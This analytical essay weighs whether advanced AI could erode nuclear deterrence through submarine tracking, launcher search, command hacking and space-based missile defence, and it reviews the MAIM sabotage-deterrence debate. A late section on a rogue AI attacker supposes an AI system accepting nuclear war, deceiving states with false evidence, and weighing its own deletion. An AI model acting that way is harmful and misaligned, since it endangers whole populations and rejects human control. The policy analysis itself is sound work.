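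However, nuclear weapons protect only what a country would risk nuclear war to keep. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win proxy wars even if every rival's arsenal stays intact. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that such a state could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. This is risky because nobody knows in advance which demand a rival's leader will refuse. A country with a secure arsenal can therefore avoid conquest but still lose influence over a long period.

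The fullest case that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence comes from a March 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, who used to work on technology policy at the White House. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that it could, because AI may make the necessary hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. AI Frontiers and the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Pimpale works, both published the article.

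### Finding submarines

Missile silos don't move, so an attacker knows where they are and only needs accurate weapons to destroy them. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret American study from 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. An arsenal's survival therefore depends mostly on its mobile weapons.

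In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Pimpale concludes that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind of attack, because the attacker would only have to find a handful of submarines and hit everything else before it could launch.

Finding that handful of submarines is very hard. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat might lose most of its cities.

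AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals from many sources. Sonar might pick up a faint noise, a magnetic sensor might register the steel hull, and a radar satellite might detect a slight wake. Pimpale would add satellites that fire pulses of light into the sea. At some frequencies, these pulses can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. The radar method also works only in certain conditions. Pimpale accepts that satellites would provide only occasional sightings. To follow a submarine continuously, the attacker would need underwater drones.

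The two sides disagree about how much AI would improve those drones. Pimpale thinks their main limitation is that they can't yet operate well on their own, which better software would probably fix. Winter-Levy points to the limited range at which they can communicate without giving themselves away and to their short battery life, which software would do much less to improve. The attacker would also need enormous numbers of drones and sensors, some of them in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

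*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The next decade would then bring a century of ordinary progress. Before the last of the United States' 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

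Superconductors can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes, but they currently need extreme cooling. One possible breakthrough is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would be much easier to use at sea. AI has shown some promise in the search for one, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared.

The submarine example is a warning to planners rather than a forecast. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. Their calculation covers only knowledge, and a navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans. Faster science would also help submarine designers if both sides had access to it.

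A state hiding its submarines also has cheaper options. It can jam enemy sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines near home, where its own sensors and ships can protect them. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

History gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Pimpale says it could track almost all of those that carried ballistic missiles. Winter-Levy also thinks the Americans were better at it than people generally recognise, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. A temporary gap in a country's defences is plainly possible, and a determined attacker could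 exploit one that lasted 20 years.

The attacker must also destroy every submarine at once. If a rival had five at sea and the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 77 percent chance of destroying all five (0.95⁵).

### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles. AI is better suited to finding them, because intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study. China has driven many of its launchers through Beijing on parade, so there are plenty of photographs to train a model on.

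Speed matters because a launcher keeps moving after someone spots it. If it travels at v kilometres an hour and the last sighting was t hours ago, it must be somewhere within a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

A launcher moving at 60 km/h could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres ten minutes after it was seen. If AI cut that delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 79 square kilometres. These figures are upper limits, since the launcher has to follow roads. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area lets it attack more launchers with the same arsenal.

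The owner can respond by driving its launchers faster. Under the formula, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be hiding in, which cancels the attacker's gain from halving the delay. The owner can also put netting over roads, dig tunnels and build decoy trucks. Lalwani cites work by the researcher Thomas MacDonald on such measures, many of which require little technology. In a crisis, the owner could even attack the satellites.

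Launchers traditionally move at night or under cloud to avoid being seen, but this may stop working because radar satellites can see through both. Pimpale thinks a large enough fleet of these satellites would expose most launchers. Decoys would still be a problem for the attacker. If it could not tell 100 real launchers from 300 false ones, it would have to destroy all 400.

### Disabling command and control

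The second route is to stop the order to retaliate from being given or received, which would be difficult to do by force. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, aircraft and underground command centres. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts, but knowing where a bunker is doesn't make it easier to destroy.

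Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear retaliation, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might blind warning systems or delay orders. AI models are quickly getting better at hacking, as shown by those that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but that range simulated a company with no defenders watching. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world. They use several separate channels and different software, and some of their equipment may not be digital.

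An attacker would also have to stay inside the network undetected until the day of the attack. If the defenders found it there, they might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to begin. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, so it would have to build a copy. The copy would be unreliable because details of the real network are secret.

Even a short delay could help an attacker destroy missiles in their silos. A country that plans to launch on warning would fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead landed. Pimpale notes that a submarine near the coast could fire missiles on a low path, covering 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. In his longer article, he estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. If false alarms or faulty data delayed them by a few more minutes, they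 might lose the silos before making a decision.

A delay is much less effective against a submarine already at sea, because its crew can respond hours or days later. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. Russia had the automatic "dead hand" system mentioned earlier. An attacker would therefore have to find the submarines as well as attack command and control.

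Countries worried about this threat could make retaliation more automatic. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might give others this authority if it feared the president could be assassinated by drone. More states might also build dead hands. These steps would make retaliation more certain, but they would also increase the risk that a false alarm or a disobedient officer would start a nuclear war.

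### The arithmetic of interception

The third route is missile defence. Suppose that n warheads arrive and the defence has a chance r of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average n(1 − r) get through, and the chance of stopping all of them is

P = rⁿ

Against 100 warheads, a defence that stops each one 99 percent of the time lets one through on average and has only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100, it must stop each one about 99.9 percent of the time (0.9¹ᐟ¹⁰⁰). If only ten warheads arrive, about 99 percent is enough for the same chance.

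| Warheads arriving | Chance of stopping each one | Average number that get through | Chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Missile defence is most useful after a counterforce strike, as in the earlier example based on McNamara's figures. Pimpale relies on this when he says missile defence makes a first strike viable.

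A defender can raise r by firing several interceptors at each warhead. Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If every shot were independent, six shots would have a 99.2 percent chance of stopping a warhead (1 − 0.45⁶), and nine would have a 99.9 percent chance. The defender would then need 60 interceptors for a 90 percent chance of stopping all of ten warheads, or 900 for the same chance against 100. Dividing the existing 44 among ten warheads would give about a 72 percent chance of stopping them all.

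Decoys multiply the number of interceptors a defence needs. Warheads spend most of their flight in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each of ten warheads came with nine decoys and the defence could not tell them apart, it would need 600 interceptors instead of 60.

AI could help missile defense most by comparing data from many sensors to distinguish warheads from decoys. It could also predict missile paths faster and perhaps help engineers design lighter interceptors. But Winter-Levy points out that the model would have to be trained on data about enemy decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide. Rivals could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data.

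The assumption that each shot hits or misses independently also matters, because if a new decoy fooled the sensors completely, the sixth shot would miss for the same reason as the first. If there were a 10 percent chance of this, no number of interceptors could raise the chance of stopping everything above 90 percent, and the defender might not discover the problem until the attack.

The attacker's search and its missile defence depend on each other. A defence that could stop ten surviving warheads would be little use if the search had missed a submarine carrying 200. If the chance of intercepting each warhead, r, were 99 percent, two of the 200 would get through on average, and the defence would stop all 200 only 13 percent of the time.

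### What a shield in space would take

A defence can avoid decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads. This phase lasts three to five minutes, so the interceptors must already be close, which usually means in orbit.

The most detailed public estimate of what this requires is for Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system with the abilities Trump asked for would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space accounting for 60 percent of that.

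SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that CBO assumed 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time. That is 780 satellites per missile. So many are needed because they orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up, and at any moment most of them are over other parts of the world. Air resistance at that height also limits each satellite to about five years of service, so the owner must replace nearly 1,600 a year at $22 million each.

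The whole space layer would cost about $720 billion over 20 years and could engage ten missiles at once, which works out to $72 billion per missile. A rival could overwhelm it by launching eleven at once. American missile submarines in 1967 carried 16 each, so a single one could exceed the design limit.

Ground-based layers would attack some of what got past. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each and four with 48 shorter-range ones. CBO concluded that the system could fully engage an attack from a country such as North Korea but that a full-scale attack by a major power would overwhelm it, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

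The American government says it is building a different system but has not said exactly what. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion. His office has repeatedly refused to brief CBO, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). At a Senate hearing in September, a CBO official stressed that CBO had not priced the military's own design and that a smaller system could cost less, according to MeriTalk's *Sen King*.

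Guetlein has described a system much more modest than a shield against Russia or China. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing equipment. This stage should deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike on American leaders. The second stage, with newer technology, is due in 2035. Defending leaders against a surprise attack would make American retaliation more certain, which could strengthen deterrence, but a rival can't easily tell whether the system will remain this limited.

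The space interceptors are the least certain part. In April 2026 the Space Force gave 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop them. According to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, by 30 November the Space Force had dropped several of the companies from parts of the competition for poor performance at the first milestone, including SpaceX, which it cut from the software work. Guetlein has said he won't go ahead with the interceptors if they cost too much. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January already doubt the project, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă "Golden Dome" al lui Trump riscă să aibă*.

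### Could AI make it affordable?

Guetlein believes the technology for space interceptors exists, and doubts only whether the United States can build enough of them at an acceptable price. Pimpale thinks AI could solve this problem.

Pimpale's argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles has the cost advantage. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while a rival's missiles still cost $1 million each, the defence would have it instead. These are his illustrative prices, and they are well below real ones. He thinks every requirement for a successful first strike is physically possible to meet and that cost has been the main obstacle.

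He expects the savings to come from office work, because engineers, lawyers and managers account for much of the cost of aerospace equipment. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, including parts, technicians and launches.

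Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, the direct costs would remain, so total costs would fall only by a factor of between two and about three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the direct costs by 68 to 80 percent.

Pimpale answers that much of a component's price also pays for office work. A star tracker, which satellites use to work out where they are pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Most of the rest pays for design and testing, spread over a few units. Military versions cost even more because of security rules and paperwork. The argument is convincing for specialised electronics but weaker for fuel, metal and launches, and it depends on hundreds of suppliers automating their work and passing on the savings. Pimpale also acknowledges that research will slow down once people cannot run experiments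 fast enough for the AI.

In his longer article, Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At CBO's price, with one interceptor per satellite, the first set would cost $2.2 trillion. If he is right about the tenfold saving, it would cost $220 billion, and replacing it every five years would cost $44 billion a year. A superpower could afford that, as he says.

At CBO's ratio of 780 interceptors per missile, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles launched together. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society report that a single modern solid-fuel missile might require at least 1,600 interceptors, which would reduce the number to about 62. Either number might be enough, but only after a very successful first strike.

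The tenfold saving would cut CBO's estimate for the space layer from $72 billion to about $7 billion per missile countered, which is still far more than another missile costs. A rival could therefore cancel out the shield by adding missiles, provided they survived the first strike. Missiles on submarines or mobile launchers might survive even if those in new silos were destroyed, so finding these submarines and launchers matters more to Pimpale's case than the price of interceptors.

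Pimpale's case also depends on a long lead. He estimates that an attacker would take two to five years to build everything once its AI was far enough ahead, but puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A follower seven months behind would have the same cost savings well before the shield was ready. Pimpale suspects that leads will grow as governments protect AI secrets and as AI speeds up its own development. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not gain enough of a lead over China, which has its own AI industry. It also argues that Russia is more vulnerable in the long run, and that the smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm.

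### Other ways to deliver a bomb

A perfect missile defence would still leave other ways to retaliate. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles to an enemy coast. A state could also send underwater drones into ports or hide small nuclear devices in an enemy country before a war. Winter-Levy compares this to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into the country.

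Smuggled bombs have drawbacks as a deterrent. They can deter an attacker only if it knows about them, but announcing them would start a search. The country that planted them would also lose some control over weapons left abroad for years, and if the other country found one in peacetime, it might treat the bomb as an attack.

Goldstein and Salib mention a threat that doesn't require delivering weapons to the enemy. A weak state could threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory if attacked, hoping the smoke would ruin the climate for everyone. This would endanger its own people first, so the threat would be believable only if its leaders thought they were about to lose everything anyway. The effect on the climate is also uncertain, since smoke from a remote site would probably differ a good deal from the smoke of burning cities.

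### Would a leader take the gamble?

Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply believe an AI system's report of the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Nobody could rehearse the attack, and the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an untested report. If the system had mistaken decoys for real weapons, the president might not find out until China retaliated.

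Winter-Levy adds that armed forces take much longer to adopt a technology than companies take to invent it. They have to test equipment, retrain people and rewrite plans, and are likely to be especially careful with nuclear war. Leaders have also held back when they had an advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and chose not to use them against it.

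Pimpale thinks accurate missiles with very small warheads could cut the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection. He also argues that an attacker that built its forces openly may never have to strike, because a rival that expected to lose might give in. But open preparation would give the rival years to respond, and smaller warheads would not reassure a leader who feared that the attack might fail.

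How much certainty a leader would want before striking first depends on which side they take in an old dispute. Many academics think a first strike is pointless unless it destroys nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, because even a tenth of the Russian arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

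An example with invented numbers shows when that difference could lead to war. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads. If the leader strikes first, five get through. If the leader waits, there is a probability q that the rival launches all 300 and they all land. A leader who cares only about how many warheads land at home will strike if 300q is more than 5, or q is above about 1.7 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the strike fails and all 300 arrive. Striking first then means an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 34.5 warheads landing, so q would have to exceed 11.5 percent. Doubt about the technology raises the threshold for striking first, but a leader might still strike in a crisis severe enough to push q above it.

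Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress would weaken the sceptical case. The outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than the threatened state can adapt. The threatened state would notice some changes, such as 100,000 interceptors being put in orbit. But the leading state could also use AI to learn more from intelligence it already collects, and the threatened state might never know that its nuclear forces had become easier to find. This is probably the most dangerous form of an AI lead, because the threatened state would have no reason to start building decoys.

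A rival that did notice could build more weapons, try to sabotage the leader's AI projects (as in MAIM), or seek a treaty. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign a treaty that helped only its rival. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, by contrast, restricted two countries that could each expect to gain from it.

He and the sceptics agree that fear of such a breakthrough could do harm even if the breakthrough never happened. Governments might enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and give launch authority to more people. Each step would protect their ability to retaliate but leave less time to recognise a false alarm.

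### When the attacker is an AI system

Nearly all of this concerns a government that wants to save its cities, which a rogue AI might not care about. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader argues that an AI system could accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving copies could rebuild. The essay's author replies that any attacker, human or not, will risk war with a smaller advantage if the things it values are hard to threaten. Such a system would not need an r anywhere near 99 percent.

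States would also have trouble choosing targets for retaliation, because the system's data centres might be in their own cities or an ally's. If the system could use false evidence to set two nuclear states against each other, it might not need to defeat anyone's arsenal.

A nuclear war would wreck power grids and chip factories and kill many of the people who run them. As long as AI depends on those people, the war would threaten an AI system's survival even if nobody aimed a missile at it. Copies stored in a bunker would be safe but could not run without electricity. A system that expected its developer to delete it anyway would have less reason to avoid a nuclear war.

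## Strategic analysis: deterring rival states' AI projects

A state that expects a rival's AI to expose its submarines or shoot down its missiles could attack the AI project before the rival builds the sensors and interceptors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. The theory, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that the threat of sabotage would discourage states from seeking AI dominance.

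### What MAIM would deter, and how

Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop any state from gaining a "strategic monopoly", their term for a decisive strategic advantage. They don't want states to attack ordinary AI research, or data centres that only run consumer services. The main route they describe to a strategic monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

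Rivals would have reason to fear such a project whether or not the leading state kept control of its AI. The state could dominate everyone else if it did, and the AI might threaten them all if it didn't.

The possible responses form a ladder:

- spying on developers' messages, phones and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, spoiling its training or making chips fail more often
- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
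- physical strikes on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so a developer might mistake sabotage for bad luck. Building a large data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, a bribed or blackmailed employee could sabotage it.

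Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to work to keep this standoff from turning into a war. They say each government should make clear what it would do at each step, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for something worse. Governments should also put large data centres far from cities and let inspectors check what the centres are doing. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, so they would not leak its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an understanding that no state will fortify its data centres, which they compare to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

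### Whether MAIM already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. In their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they say only that they expect MAIM to become the default.

States probably have the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence depends on each side knowing that the other is ready to use sabotage.

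Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that either the American or the Chinese government thinks in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese official opinion describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If neither government has noticed the threat, it can't do much to deter them.

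### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two work quite differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the threatener acts | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What prompts it to act | A nuclear attack | Signs of a bid for AI dominance |
| Damage | Ruins the attacker's country | Delays a project, unless the conflict escalates |
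| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres |

Retaliating after a nuclear attack saves nobody, so strategists worried that the threat would not be believed. MAIM's threat is more credible in this respect because sabotage stops or delays the rival's project. It works mainly by denial, which means that a state is deterred because it expects its project to be stopped or delayed. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, the threat can therefore deter a state that would never find out who had sabotaged it.

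Relying on sabotage also creates pressure to strike early, because a government has to use it while it still works. A government with missile submarines at sea can absorb an attack, find out what happened and respond later. Mazarr argues that whichever side reached superintelligence before being hit could then block the other's attack. This gives the racing state a reason to hurry and hide its work, and its rival a reason to strike sooner. In his view, MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which was stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike.

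Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never depended on matching nuclear deterrence. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China would each be sabotaging a rival that could destroy their cities.

The blurred threshold also weakens the threat, because AI could take over research gradually, with no obvious turning point, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, warns of salami tactics, in which a state enlarges its data centres and training runs in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure, and no rival has tried to find out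 exactly how destructive it would have to be. But a national blackout is obvious once it happens, while a developer might cross a vague limit on AI research without outsiders noticing, or without realising it had done so.

A government is more likely to be willing to sabotage a project because the damage may be repairable. For the same reason, it would have to keep attacking. Three attacks that each delayed an 18-month project by six months would stretch it to three years, and each attack might reveal a weakness that the developer could then fix. Governments might also sabotage a project on weaker evidence than they would want before a more destructive attack.

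Covert sabotage lowers the risk of retaliation because the victim may blame a software fault, but this secrecy can weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that states can use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that blames its own software won't recognize the warning. A government usually needs to know who sabotaged a project to take the attack as a warning, though the sabotage can stop the project either way.

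### When the prize is very large

The belief that makes a state want to stop a rival's project also makes the rival want to finish it. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state and holding back is worth 20. If rivals sabotage the project, the state ends up with −10. If they succeed with probability s, racing is worth

100(1 − s) − 10s = 100 − 110s

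so the state holds back only if s is above about 0.73. If winning were worth 1,000, s would have to be above 0.97, which is a lot to ask of any saboteur.

The rivals could try to make failure worse for the state by also attacking its other assets. If that left the state with −500, s would have to exceed only 0.65. Threats against non-AI assets could therefore make MAIM a much stronger deterrent, but they are harder to believe because carrying them out could start a major war.

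Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. In the example, holding back would then also be worth −10, so the state would race unless sabotage was certain to succeed. An AI system that expects its owner to shut it down whatever it does is in much the same position.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if the state raced anyway. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused to negotiate as the sabotage got worse, its rivals would learn that it was hostile. That last benefit is doubtful, because a government that fears attack may refuse inspections to protect itself.

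A more promising approach is to increase the benefits of restraint. Two governments that developed AI at a similar pace could each expect to share in the benefits without being dominated. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also be willing to limit its own projects if the United States did the same. Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

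In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarises the case for MAIM as starting from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state could get that far ahead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so past progress can't settle whether it would.

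Governments' beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first may matter as much as its actual size. In Two Moonshots, another RAND exercise, Smith and colleagues had players consider what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. The players' views on this advantage affected how seriously they considered options that might destabilise relations with China. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether such an advantage would last.

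A country with little AI of its own may be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Seeing a rival's project

To sabotage a rival's AI project at the right time, a state needs to know how far the project has got. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but improvements in algorithms are harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American policymakers said they were surprised.

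Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it is spread across many companies and sites. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, where security is lax. If so, the United States is more likely to misjudge China than China is to misjudge the United States. Spying can raise tensions, because the methods used to monitor a project can also be used to steal from it. A government might also plant false information to make its projects look less advanced than they are.

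If a recursion is unlikely at any given time, most alarms could be false. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is about to start one. An intelligence agency would detect a real one 90 percent of the time, but would also raise the alarm in 10 percent of cases when there was nothing to find. The chance that an alarm is right is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

A government might attack anyway. If it thought missing a real recursion would be more than about twice as bad as attacking by mistake, an alarm with a one-in-three chance of being right would be enough reason for it to attack.

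Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. This seems less likely than in a nuclear crisis, where destroying a rival's missiles protects a country's own cities. Destroying a rival's data centres does little to protect a country's own, because the rival still has its hackers and missiles. The spiral would be more plausible if the rival's AI were also its best tool for sabotage.

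Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The first point is only partly convincing, because a policy of sabotage requires rivals to act on what they think they see. The extra time would help only if rivals noticed that the recursion had started.

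Inspections could reduce these errors, but MAIM also gives governments a reason to leave AI companies open to spying. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, because it would stop rivals from seeing what the companies were doing. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Security that stops criminals but not a major intelligence agency might satisfy both aims for now, though it will be harder to achieve as AI gives criminals better hacking tools.

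### Would China carry out the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think the threat lacks credibility. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja see fewer obstacles, because the most advanced projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The two sides may have different aims in mind, since disrupting one training run takes far less than crippling a country's whole AI industry.

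A Chinese missile strike on a US data centre might also look like the start of a nuclear war, even if the owner had carefully chosen a remote site. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike on the United States that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who was writing in a personal capacity, estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is

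0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China delays American AI by force, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down, which could mean a war between nuclear powers. Much of the 25 percent consists of cases where China has already attacked, which isn't deterrence in the usual sense. Delaney notes that the United States might never race if it expected such attacks, which would be a better result, but his estimate doesn't count this case separately.

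These numbers are personal judgements, and Delaney's reasons are more informative. China might act because its government puts its own survival first and couldn't rely on American promises, which wouldn't bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. This is the commitment problem from the bargaining model. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but the United States may not want to limit itself this way, and China would need a way to check that it had.

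China might decide against sabotaging American AI projects because it fears retaliation, or because it expects to keep up by copying or stealing American models. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might see the danger too late. A war over Taiwan could make sabotage more likely, because attacks on American soil would no longer seem so extreme.

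### Resilience instead of sabotage

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and remaining able to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. This is almost the opposite of keeping AI projects vulnerable, and it would leave an opponent with less to gain from sabotage or aggression.

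AGI Rideout puts avoiding disaster first and tries to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders. It does not aim to win the AGI race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller think the expectation of a huge and lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous because it encourages an all-out race.

Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, covers relations with China in more detail. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence work, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-related attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry.

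Hendrycks and colleagues would object to hardening data centres because they compare it to building missile defences. Mazarr sees resilience as more like a secure second-strike capability. Cold War strategists generally favoured protecting missiles but not cities, which gives some support to both views.

The right comparison depends partly on what the data centre does. If it helps armed forces and hospitals keep working after an attack, protecting it should be stabilising. If it is about to produce a superintelligence, a rival may see protecting it as preparation for conquest. One data centre could do both, and outsiders might not be able to tell which purpose was more important.

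The two approaches also assume different kinds of progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one country absolute dominance. Resilience would then have time to work, and Jackson argues that modest differences in it could compound into decisive advantages between countries. But if a recursion gave one state an overwhelming lead within a year, dispersed data centres and backup generators might not save its rival, which would then find a promise not to attack hardest to keep.

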